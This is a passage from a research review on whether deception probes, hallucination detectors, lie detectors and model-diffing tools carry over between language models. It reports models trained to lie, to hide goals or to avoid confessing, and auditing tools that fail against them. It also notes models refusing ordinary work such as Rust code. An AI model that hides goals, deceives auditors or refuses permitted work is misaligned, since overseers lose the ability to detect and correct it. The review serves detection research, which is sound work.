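|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8 of 26 | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 33 of 34 | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 23 of 48 | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 27 of 62 | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the 27B model's average AUROC to 0.983 on the four styles left out of training. Kumar concludes that the original probe failed because its training data was too uniform. But this experiment also used layer 34 instead of layer 27. A probe trained without any style examples already averaged 0.921 on the same four left-out styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the change of layer.

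The normal test could not show this difference, because the probe was almost perfect at both layers. A team that refits a probe should therefore choose the layer using examples at least as varied as those it will be used on.

Changing the kind of deception lowers performance even more than changing the style. In *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.863, 0.908 and 0.936 on held-out examples from their own dataset, on Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Probes tested on a different deception dataset, with the model unchanged, averaged 0.468 over 30 tests. Kumar's 27B probe, trained on factual questions, scored 0.147 on MASK. Success on many models is therefore weak evidence that a procedure will work on a new kind of deception, even on those same models.

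Nearly all these procedures also rely on models instructed to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies a more natural case, Qwen3 models that conceal facts about politically sensitive topics. Probes detected false answers about as well as a language model asked to classify the answers, and used less compute.

### What a successful refit shows

If one recipe gives good probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, a linear classifier can separate the two kinds of text in all three models, but the probes may rely on different features. Suppose the test prompts in a dataset are both more formal and more often multiple-choice than the ordinary ones. The probe on one model might respond to the formal tone and the probe on another to the answer options, and both could have an AUROC of 0.75. Comparing the two probes' scores prompt by prompt would help show whether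 they respond to the same feature, which similar AUROCs do not show. Kim and Han's comparison of directions through anchors is more direct evidence of shared structure.

The probes may also respond to something other than the intended property in every model. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard evaluation-awareness probes mostly follow the format of the prompt. Kumar found a similar problem with deception probes. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may not have deceived anyone, typically because it answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe recognised these as easily as the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on the 4B model. The probe therefore detects the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model follows it.

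Heidari and colleagues checked whether their probe's scores predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention that it might be in a test. The correlation was below 0.19 on all six models, and on four of them a random direction predicted these mentions at least as well as the probe's direction. But adding the probe's direction to the activations of some of the models made such mentions more common.

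Manek also found little connection between how well a probe performs on a model and how well the model itself recognises tests, as did Nayan and colleagues. Llama 3.2 1B had the best probe in Manek's study, yet when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, it was right only 51% of the time. Across the models in Nayan and colleagues' study, the probe's AUROC did not correlate significantly with how well the model could identify test transcripts.

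### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

A tool can also work on one model and fail on another because the two learned the same behaviour through different training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* with 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

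Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on answers that revealed nothing or a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that confess.

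An investigator agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A judge model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Average success |
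|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of the answer, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means another language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

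The effect of the five tools that use a model's internals depended heavily on how the model was trained. These tools included two kinds of steering and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and then had ordinary fine-tuning against confession. On the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

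The best tool overall, which gives the model raw text to continue, had the same weakness. Investigations using it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. But on models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

These models all started from the same weights, so unrelated coordinates cannot explain the differences. A team that tests a tool only on models trained in one way could easily overestimate how well it works on models trained differently. But the success rates depend on the investigating agent as well as the tool. The agent never used the basic version of text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming tests in a model that cheats on such tests, but the agent did not follow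 up on this clue.

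## Do detectors that read only text transfer better than probes?

Detectors that read only text usually transfer better than frozen probes, because they do not depend on the internal representations of the model that wrote the text. In tests on invented facts and unsupported claims, changing the model that wrote the text has typically lowered AUROC by a few hundredths. But these detectors can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake if the two read the same.

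### How a reader model works

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built a detector for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It flags answers containing claims that the documents do not support, in four steps:

1. The writer, such as GPT-4, produces an answer.
2. A second model, the reader, processes the documents, the question and the answer as one text, without generating anything.
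3. The detector takes the reader's activations at a middle layer and averages them over the tokens of the answer.
4. A linear probe turns this average into a score.

GPT-4's activations never enter the calculation. It therefore does not matter whether they match the reader's, or whether anyone outside OpenAI can see them.

Rathmayr and colleagues fitted the probe on 15,090 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers by six models, and tested it on 2,700 others. The AUROC was 0.879 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the reader and 0.894 with the 14-billion-parameter version. They also asked four reader models whether each answer contained anything unsupported, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, but they tried just one wording of the question.

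The pooled figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because the share of answers with unsupported claims varies by writer, from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. Suppose two writers each produce 100 answers, of which 10 are bad for the first writer and 50 for the second. A detector that only recognised the writer's style, and gave every answer from the second writer the same higher score, would have an AUROC of 0.74 on the pooled answers but 0.5 on each writer separately. When calculated separately for each writer, the 14-billion-parameter reader's AUROC averaged 0.857 and ranged from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2-13B.

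### Changing the writer

Obeso and colleagues built a detector of invented facts for each of five models: two sizes of Llama and one model each from Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The detectors combine a linear probe with LoRA adapters in the model. They trained each detector on its own model's answers, then tested it by running the other four models' answers through that same model. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers.

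Larger readers did better on every writer's text, but they also had more adapter weights, which may explain part of the advantage. All the readers did worse on text from larger writers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large writer's text may contain correct facts that a smaller reader has not learned and so cannot distinguish from invented ones.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found a similar advantage for large readers on short trivia answers. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the reader's input, as if they were extra tokens, and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the reader's own weights unchanged. They compared three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested transfer to and from Gemma 3 12B.

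Each detector generally did best on answers written by the model it was built on, perhaps partly because it had been trained on that model's answers. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model used to read them.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar models more directly by removing one model's answers at a time from the training data. RAGTruth has answers from all six models to every question, so in one version the researchers also kept the test questions out of training. AUROC fell by an average of 0.003, with changes for individual models ranging from −0.018 to +0.013. They estimate that an unfamiliar model lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023, and newer ones may make different kinds of mistake.

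In an earlier experiment, *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) used a probe on Gemma 2 models to detect errors in text by OpenAI's closed models. Performance was measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contain an error) with recall (the share of texts with an error that are flagged). The probe scored 0.99 on news summaries with details invented by GPT-4.1-mini. It scored 0.75 on stories with endings by o4-mini that contradicted the beginning, such as a bald character going for a haircut. In each dataset, the tested sentences all came from one writer, so these results do not show that one probe works across writers.

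Changing the kind of text can lower scores more than changing the model that wrote it. On a second dataset, HaluEval, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two datasets and tested on a third, AUROC was between 0.516 and 0.625, even though Gemma 3 12B both wrote and read the text throughout.

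### Changing the reader

Replacing the reader brings back the problem of transferring probes between models. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test their probes on other readers, but they expect the probes to fail there, as frozen probes generally do on unrelated models. Even accidentally loading the same reader at a different numerical precision during development lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

However, refitting is fairly easy. The old labels remain valid, and Rathmayr and colleagues say that running the texts through a new reader takes less than an hour on a single A100 processor. The team can also keep its old reader, no matter how often the writer changes.

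### Does the writer's own probe do better?

Probes that predict whether an answer is correct seem to gain little from using the activations of the model that wrote it. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on the model that answers with probes on other models. The other models' probes did just as well on mathematics questions, and about as well on factual questions for two of the three models.

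The activations of the model that wrote the text could still contain extra information that these averages don't show. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a probe that recognises hard questions can predict any model's mistakes fairly well. Using the writing model's own activations might help on the questions where models differ, yet hardly change the average.

Some errors are obvious enough in the text that a detector can find them without a reader model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier used ten simple features of written conclusions, such as length and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it had an AUROC of 0.947 under the stricter labels, compared with 0.818 for probes on the writer model. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

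### Methods that need no training

Another group of methods avoids the problem of coordinates because there are no fitted weights to carry over. The simplest is perplexity, which measures how improbable the writer found its own words. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.04 and the perplexity is 2.9. If all three have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. The method treats high perplexity as a sign of an invented answer, although unusual phrasing of a correct answer also raises it.

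Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the meaning instead of the wording. A team asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If eight agree and two give another answer, it is 0.50 (using natural logarithms), and if they split evenly into five groups, it is 1.61.

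Deng and colleagues tested six methods of this kind on the eight models and seven benchmarks they used for CHORD. The table gives each method's average AUROC across the eight models, along with its lowest and highest averages on individual models.

| Method | Sign of an invented answer | Needed from the writer | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Improbable tokens | Token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.64–0.67 |
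| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers differ in meaning | Repeated answers | 0.70 | 0.69–0.72 |
| EigenScore | Repeated answers have varied activations | Repeated answers, activations | 0.69 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Lexical similarity | Repeated answers differ in wording | Repeated answers | 0.67 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Stated confidence | The model gives a low number when asked | One more reply | 0.53 | 0.52–0.55 |
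| InterrogateLLM | The model cannot reconstruct the question from the answer | One more reply | 0.72 | 0.71–0.74 |

The performance of the six methods varied little from one family to another, but none did especially well on any model, and all scored below CHORD. They also need different kinds of access. Stated confidence needs only a chat window. Perplexity needs token probabilities, which a chat window does not normally show, and EigenScore needs the activations of the model that wrote the text.

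On long answers, a probe fitted to the model that wrote them can do much better than perplexity or semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to requests for detailed facts, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85 for a linear probe, 0.76 for perplexity and 0.72 for semantic entropy. On short trivia answers, token-level entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, scored 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92. Semantic entropy also requires sampling, and Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer.

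### A lie detector that questions the writer

An early result on transfer came from a detector that needs only a conversation with the model. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) defined a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under ordinary conditions. After a suspected lie, they asked 48 fixed yes/no questions, returning the conversation to its earlier state after each reply. Some of the questions concern lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", while others concern unrelated facts or have no clear answer. A logistic regression then predicted from the 48 replies whether the model had lied.

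The classifier works like a probe whose 48 coordinates mean the same thing for every model, because each coordinate is the reply to a fixed question. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained it on GPT-3.5 and applied it unchanged to other models. When they told the models to lie, AUROC was 0.88 on Alpaca-7B and 0.80 on Vicuna-7B. They also tested nine versions of LLaMA that they had trained to lie, and AUROC was at least 0.75 on eight of them but only 0.46 on the ninth.

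Later tests on other kinds of lies were less encouraging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the method did little better than chance in many settings when Kretschmar and colleagues tested it on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed.

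Cooney and colleagues then tried the method on 13 models that they had trained to hide something, such as one that assumes the user is female but denies it when asked. They refitted the classifier on each model, using the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the original models were told to lie about trivia, but 0.50 on the trained models. AUROC fell less, from 0.93 to 0.62, so the alarm threshold accounts for part of the failure.

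Cooney and colleagues refitted the classifier each time, so this result cannot come from using weights fitted to another model. Training the models to lie was not the only cause either, because the classifier still did little better than chance when the researchers instead instructed models to hide what they assumed about the user's gender. The classifier seems to detect some kinds of lie much better than others.

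Two activation probes also did badly on the trained models, with median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65. The best detector was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's written reasoning as well as its answer and scored 0.82. This comparison favours GPT-5.5 Pro, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed its hidden belief.

### The same false sentence from two writers

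Suppose two models write that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, when the correct year is 1889. Model A has not learned the date reliably. When asked ten times, it gives 1899 six times and 1889 four times. Model B originally gave 1889 every time, but its developer trained it to give customers false dates, and it now gives 1899 every time. It still uses the correct date in other tasks, such as calculating the tower's age.

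A reader model receives the same words in both cases, so it computes the same activations and the same score. If it has learned the correct date, it can flag both sentences as false, but it cannot distinguish the lie from the mistake. Over many such pairs, its AUROC for this distinction would be exactly 0.5, no matter how large the reader is or how well the probe is trained.

Semantic entropy is 0.67 for A, whose answers vary, and 0 for B, whose answers always agree, so it wrongly makes B's lie look more reliable than A's mistake. Perplexity would probably be misleading in the same way, because B's training has made "1899" a very probable continuation.

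More context can help the reader. If B were lying because of an instruction in the conversation, a reader given that instruction could identify the lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsehoods that the transcript exposes from those that require knowledge of the particular model. Text monitors can do well when the evidence is visible. In one test of agents secretly pursuing a second task, the best monitor given only the agents' actions had an AUROC of 0.977, close to the best probe's 0.987.

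Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case much like A and B. Two versions of Qwen3.6-27B both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts contained nothing a text reader could use to tell which version was lying. A probe on the models' activations had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate.

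The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997 across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. The median was 0.908. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median of 0.913. Researchers ask the model whether it answered truthfully, then compare the probabilities it assigns to an admission and a denial. They can do this even if the model would always write the denial. Detecting these lies therefore required access to the model that wrote them, but not necessarily to its activations.

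Pacchiardi and colleagues also put their follow-up questions to the model that wrote the text, and there is some evidence that this method can separate lies from other false statements. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying. But its scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next replies, so a model that lied once and was then honest could escape detection.

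A probe can also fail when it reads the activations of the model that wrote the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider only when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting, in which case its activations would contain no lie to detect.

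## How are prompts found that make several models behave differently, and what have they shown?

Researchers usually find these prompts by running a large collection through several models and keeping the ones whose answers differ most. Some instead keep the whole collection and look for patterns in the differences. These searches have found tens of thousands of prompts that models answer very differently, as well as some consistent differences between developers' models. But tests of whether a difference recurs on new prompts have mostly compared a model with its own successor, not with a model from another family.

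### Dilemmas that divide twelve models

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for weak points in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They reasoned that if a specification is vague or contradicts itself, models trained on it will interpret it differently.

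One study drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request meant to force a choice between the two values. Neutral requests often allowed an easy compromise, so the model also wrote versions that leaned heavily towards one value or the other. This gave more than 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were clearly distinct. In one request, which sets "task adherence" against "business optimization", a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

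Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Asking a model to rate the answers directly gave inconsistent numbers, so Zhang and colleagues scored them in two steps. Claude 4 Opus first wrote seven sample strategies for each value, from extremely opposed (0) to extremely favourable (6). A language model then matched each of the twelve answers to the closest strategy on both scales.

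The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

Suppose the twelve answers to the cloud request get these scores:

- Task adherence: 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1
- Business optimization: 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2

Both sets average 3. For task adherence, the squared distances from the average add up to 32, so the standard deviation is √(32/12) = 1.63. For business optimization they add up to 6, which gives √(6/12) = 0.71. The disagreement score is the larger of the two, 1.63. Zhang and colleagues kept requests that scored at least 1.5, so they would keep this one.

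If the standard deviation of the models' scores is 1.5, at least two models are 3 or more points apart. When the lowest and highest scores differ by R, every score lies within R/2 of their midpoint, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most (R/2)². The average squared distance from the mean is no larger, because the mean is the point that minimizes average squared distance. The standard deviation is therefore at most R/2, so a standard deviation of 1.5 requires R to be at least 3. On the seven-point scale, a gap of 3 separates a neutral answer from an extreme one, or an answer that favours a value from one that opposes it.

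A large gap between two models does not guarantee a large standard deviation across the group. If eleven models score 1 and the twelfth scores 6, the gap is 5 points but the standard deviation is only 1.38. The threshold is therefore more likely to select requests that split the models into groups than requests on which only one model differs. More than 220,000 requests produced strong disagreement between at least one pair of models, but only a little over 70,000 produced strong disagreement across the whole group. Removing similar requests left 43,960.

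### What the dilemmas revealed about specifications

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement points to problems in OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models used the specification to label answers by the five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The judges agreed with each other only moderately. In the table, an answer counts as flagged if a majority of the judges did not label it compliant. Each row is based on 1,000 requests.

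| Requests sampled from | At least one model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The full collection | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues grouped requests by how much five OpenAI models disagreed. All five answers were flagged as breaking the specification's rules for 0.7% of low-disagreement requests and 9.7% of high-disagreement requests. They argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In one example, a request for information could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. Answering conflicts with the specification's safety rules, but refusing conflicts with its instruction to assume good intentions.

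The rise to 9.7% is weaker evidence for this argument than it appears, because the judges flagged far more answers in general on divisive requests. Among requests where they flagged at least one model's answer, they flagged all five in 4.6% of cases in the full collection and 6.2% where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Most of the increase could therefore come from divisive requests being harder to answer acceptably. Even at the highest level of disagreement, the judges passed at least one answer for about 90% of requests.

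Disagreement between models also exposed gaps in the specification that a compliance check would miss. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and the judges passed every answer. Only some of the models also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, but the specification gave the judges no reason to prefer these more helpful answers.

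### What they revealed about the models

Some disagreements exposed clear mistakes. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller models wrote it. When an undecided voter asked for a one-sided recommendation, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris.

Differences in answers can come from software outside the models. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a plan to study synthetic biology, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of its disagreements with Claude 4 Sonnet on biology to a safety classifier that Anthropic runs alongside Opus. Such differences may be weak evidence of how the two models were trained.

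Zhang and colleagues also looked for answers that differed by at least 4 points from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most such answers. Grok 4 often complied with requests that other models declined, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined requests that other models treated as harmless.

Zhang and colleagues compared developers by having Claude 4 Opus read the answers to the divisive requests and list the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others. They then sorted these values into 26 categories. Ethical responsibility was more common in Claude models' answers, emotional depth in those of Gemini and Grok, and efficiency in those of OpenAI's models. Models from the same company did not group together in other categories, such as "business effectiveness", which some models expressed 4.5 times as often as others.

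These priorities come from requests that Zhang and colleagues selected because the models disagreed on them, so they may not reflect how the models behave in ordinary use. The choice of models also matters. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that when language models label text, their labels vary much more between developers than among one developer's models. A panel of models from a single company could therefore miss many of the prompts that would divide a broader panel.

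### Sending judges only the most divisive items

Disagreement between models can also reduce the number of human judgments needed to rank them. People often compare two models by judging pairs of answers, which takes many judgments when the models are closely matched. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), detecting a difference with 90% reliability takes 73 judgments if people prefer one model 69% of the time. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin above 50%, so a 60% preference would need about 260.

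Maximum discrepancy competition tries to get more information from each judgment by choosing the items on which two systems differ most. Researchers first used the idea to compare computer vision systems. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, adapted it to language models. For each pair of models, they repeatedly choose the prompt with the lowest value of

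similarity of the two answers + λ × similarity to the prompts already chosen

The second term, weighted by λ, stops the method from choosing many versions of one prompt. People then pick the better answer or declare a tie, and a chess-style Elo rating turns the results into a ranking. The number of judgments depends on the number of models, not on how many prompts the researchers search.

Two models can give very different answers that are equally good or bad, and a prompt that produces such answers does little to rank them. But the method shows where models' strengths differ. Among eight models from that period, WizardLM-13B ranked fourth in writing and last in mathematical reasoning.

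Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the method to reward models, which score answers during training so that a language model can learn to produce better ones. For a prompt with two candidate answers, they compute

discrepancy = |(A's score for answer 1 − A's score for answer 2) − (B's score for answer 1 − B's score for answer 2)|

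Suppose reward model A gives the two answers 0.9 and 0.2, and reward model B gives them 0.3 and 0.6. A scores the first answer 0.7 higher than the second, and B scores it 0.3 lower, so the discrepancy is |0.7 − (−0.3)| = 1.0.

Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five answers each. Judging every pair of answers would have taken 10,000 comparisons, so they used only 450, the ten most divisive for each of the 45 pairs of reward models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers instead of a person, but on 200 items it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The ranking of the reward models changed little over five runs with different prompts and answers, but was much less stable when items were chosen at random.

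The ranking differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard test with fixed questions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than its position there would suggest, coming last and agreeing with the judge on only 24.9% of its items. When two reward models prefer different answers, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average rate has to be close to 50%, and the ten rates average 49.9%. A low rate means that the judge usually sides with the other model when the two disagree. It doesn't measure how often they disagree, so a rate of 24.9% does not mean that the Skywork model would be wrong on three-quarters of ordinary comparisons.

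### Describing differences in words

Selecting prompts gives researchers a list of cases, which they still have to interpret. Model diffing looks for general patterns in how two models differ over a shared set of prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat and a pipeline that reads only the models' answers:

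1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with the two answers and lists how they differ.
2. The pipeline removes the models' names and groups descriptions with similar meanings, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up together.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The pipeline assigns the hypothesis to the model named in most of the descriptions. It drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

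Kempf and colleagues then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge model decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. They calculated

frequency = prompts where the judge picked either model / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picked the predicted model / prompts where it picked either model

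Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Some earlier work combined accuracy and how often a behaviour appears into a single score, but this can hide important differences. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, gets the same score as one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55% of the time.

| Model being compared | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
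|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| The same model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| The same preview | Uses clear formatting, headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

Kempf and colleagues compared an altered Qwen model with the original, and the Gemini preview with the stable release. Direct counts supported two of their findings. The altered Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, and the share of Gemini answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

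They also tried a method based on sparse autoencoders. It runs both models' answers through Llama 3.3 70B as a reader model, breaks the reader's activations into features, and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. On average, its hypotheses were about as accurate and as widely applicable as those of the text-based pipeline, but they tended to describe smaller details. For example, the text-based pipeline found that the Gemini preview used more tables, while the autoencoder method found more of the pipe and hyphen characters that form them. The text-based pipeline is therefore easier to interpret, although the autoencoder method was better at detecting extra mathematical notation.

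Both methods missed the main difference in a third comparison, between a Gemma model and a version trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. They did detect that the altered model's answers were shorter and more repetitive. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption. Kempf and colleagues generated 200 answers to each of those from each model, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user. But the altered model did make the assumption on more direct prompts, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding.

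*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model and its fine-tuned version give to every possible next token, which can differ even when the models' written answers look alike. Comparing models from different families this way would be harder because their vocabularies differ. When Kempf and colleagues tried a similar method on the two Gemini versions, it mostly found differences in formatting.

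None of the three comparisons involved models from different families. The text-based pipeline needs only written answers, so it would run on such models, but these results do not show how well it would work. Models from different developers differ in many ways at once, so it could be hard to find the difference that matters among others that are easy to find.

### Finding differences inside two unrelated models

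A crosscoder compares the activations of two models directly, even if their widths differ. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but learns one set of features for both models. For the same piece of text, it approximates the two activations as

activation in model A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

activation in model B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Each f is the strength of one feature, and most are zero on any given text. The strengths are the same in both equations, but each feature has a separate direction in each model, such as a₁ and b₁. The models therefore don't need to share coordinates. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A's activations, its direction in B is zero and the feature belongs to A alone.

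An ordinary crosscoder rarely finds features that only one model has, because training rewards features that are useful for both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and left the rest shared. They trained one crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and another on GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. Each crosscoder was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. The models sometimes split text into tokens differently, for example "1989" into one token or two, so the researchers paired activations at points where both models had read the same text.

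The features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and narrower ones about Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they had not expected.

Researchers tested what these features do by steering the models, strengthening or weakening each feature. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening its party-alignment feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. Strengthening the copyright feature in GPT-OSS made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was supposed to reproduce.

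Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether the features existed in only one model. They fitted a separate linear map between the two models, used it to transfer each feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. The main features all got the maximum score of 5. This is useful evidence because the map does not depend on the crosscoder. But a high score could mean that the map failed to transfer a direction that does exist in the other model. Even between two Gemma models, some of Chen and colleagues' transferred steering vectors had almost no effect.

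The party-alignment feature appeared in all three training runs, which used different random seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the supposedly exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using crosscoders to find possible differences to investigate. A researcher who finds the copyright feature, for instance, could ask several models for song lyrics or passages from novels and compare how often they refuse.

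When a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, can discuss the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having any one direction that matches Qwen's. When researchers compare a model with its successor, a feature may look new only because its direction has rotated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends treating exclusive features as hypotheses that need further testing.

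### From a single answer to a stable trait

To show that two models differ on a prompt, researchers have to compare many answers from each. If Llama refuses a request and Qwen answers it, asking again might give the opposite result. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how many answers different methods need to detect a difference. In one test, half the stories in one set were about male doctors, compared with 80% in the other. Two of the more reliable pattern-finding methods missed this difference with 10 stories in each set but found it with 50. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement using one answer from each model, so their scores cannot separate lasting differences on a prompt from chance variation.

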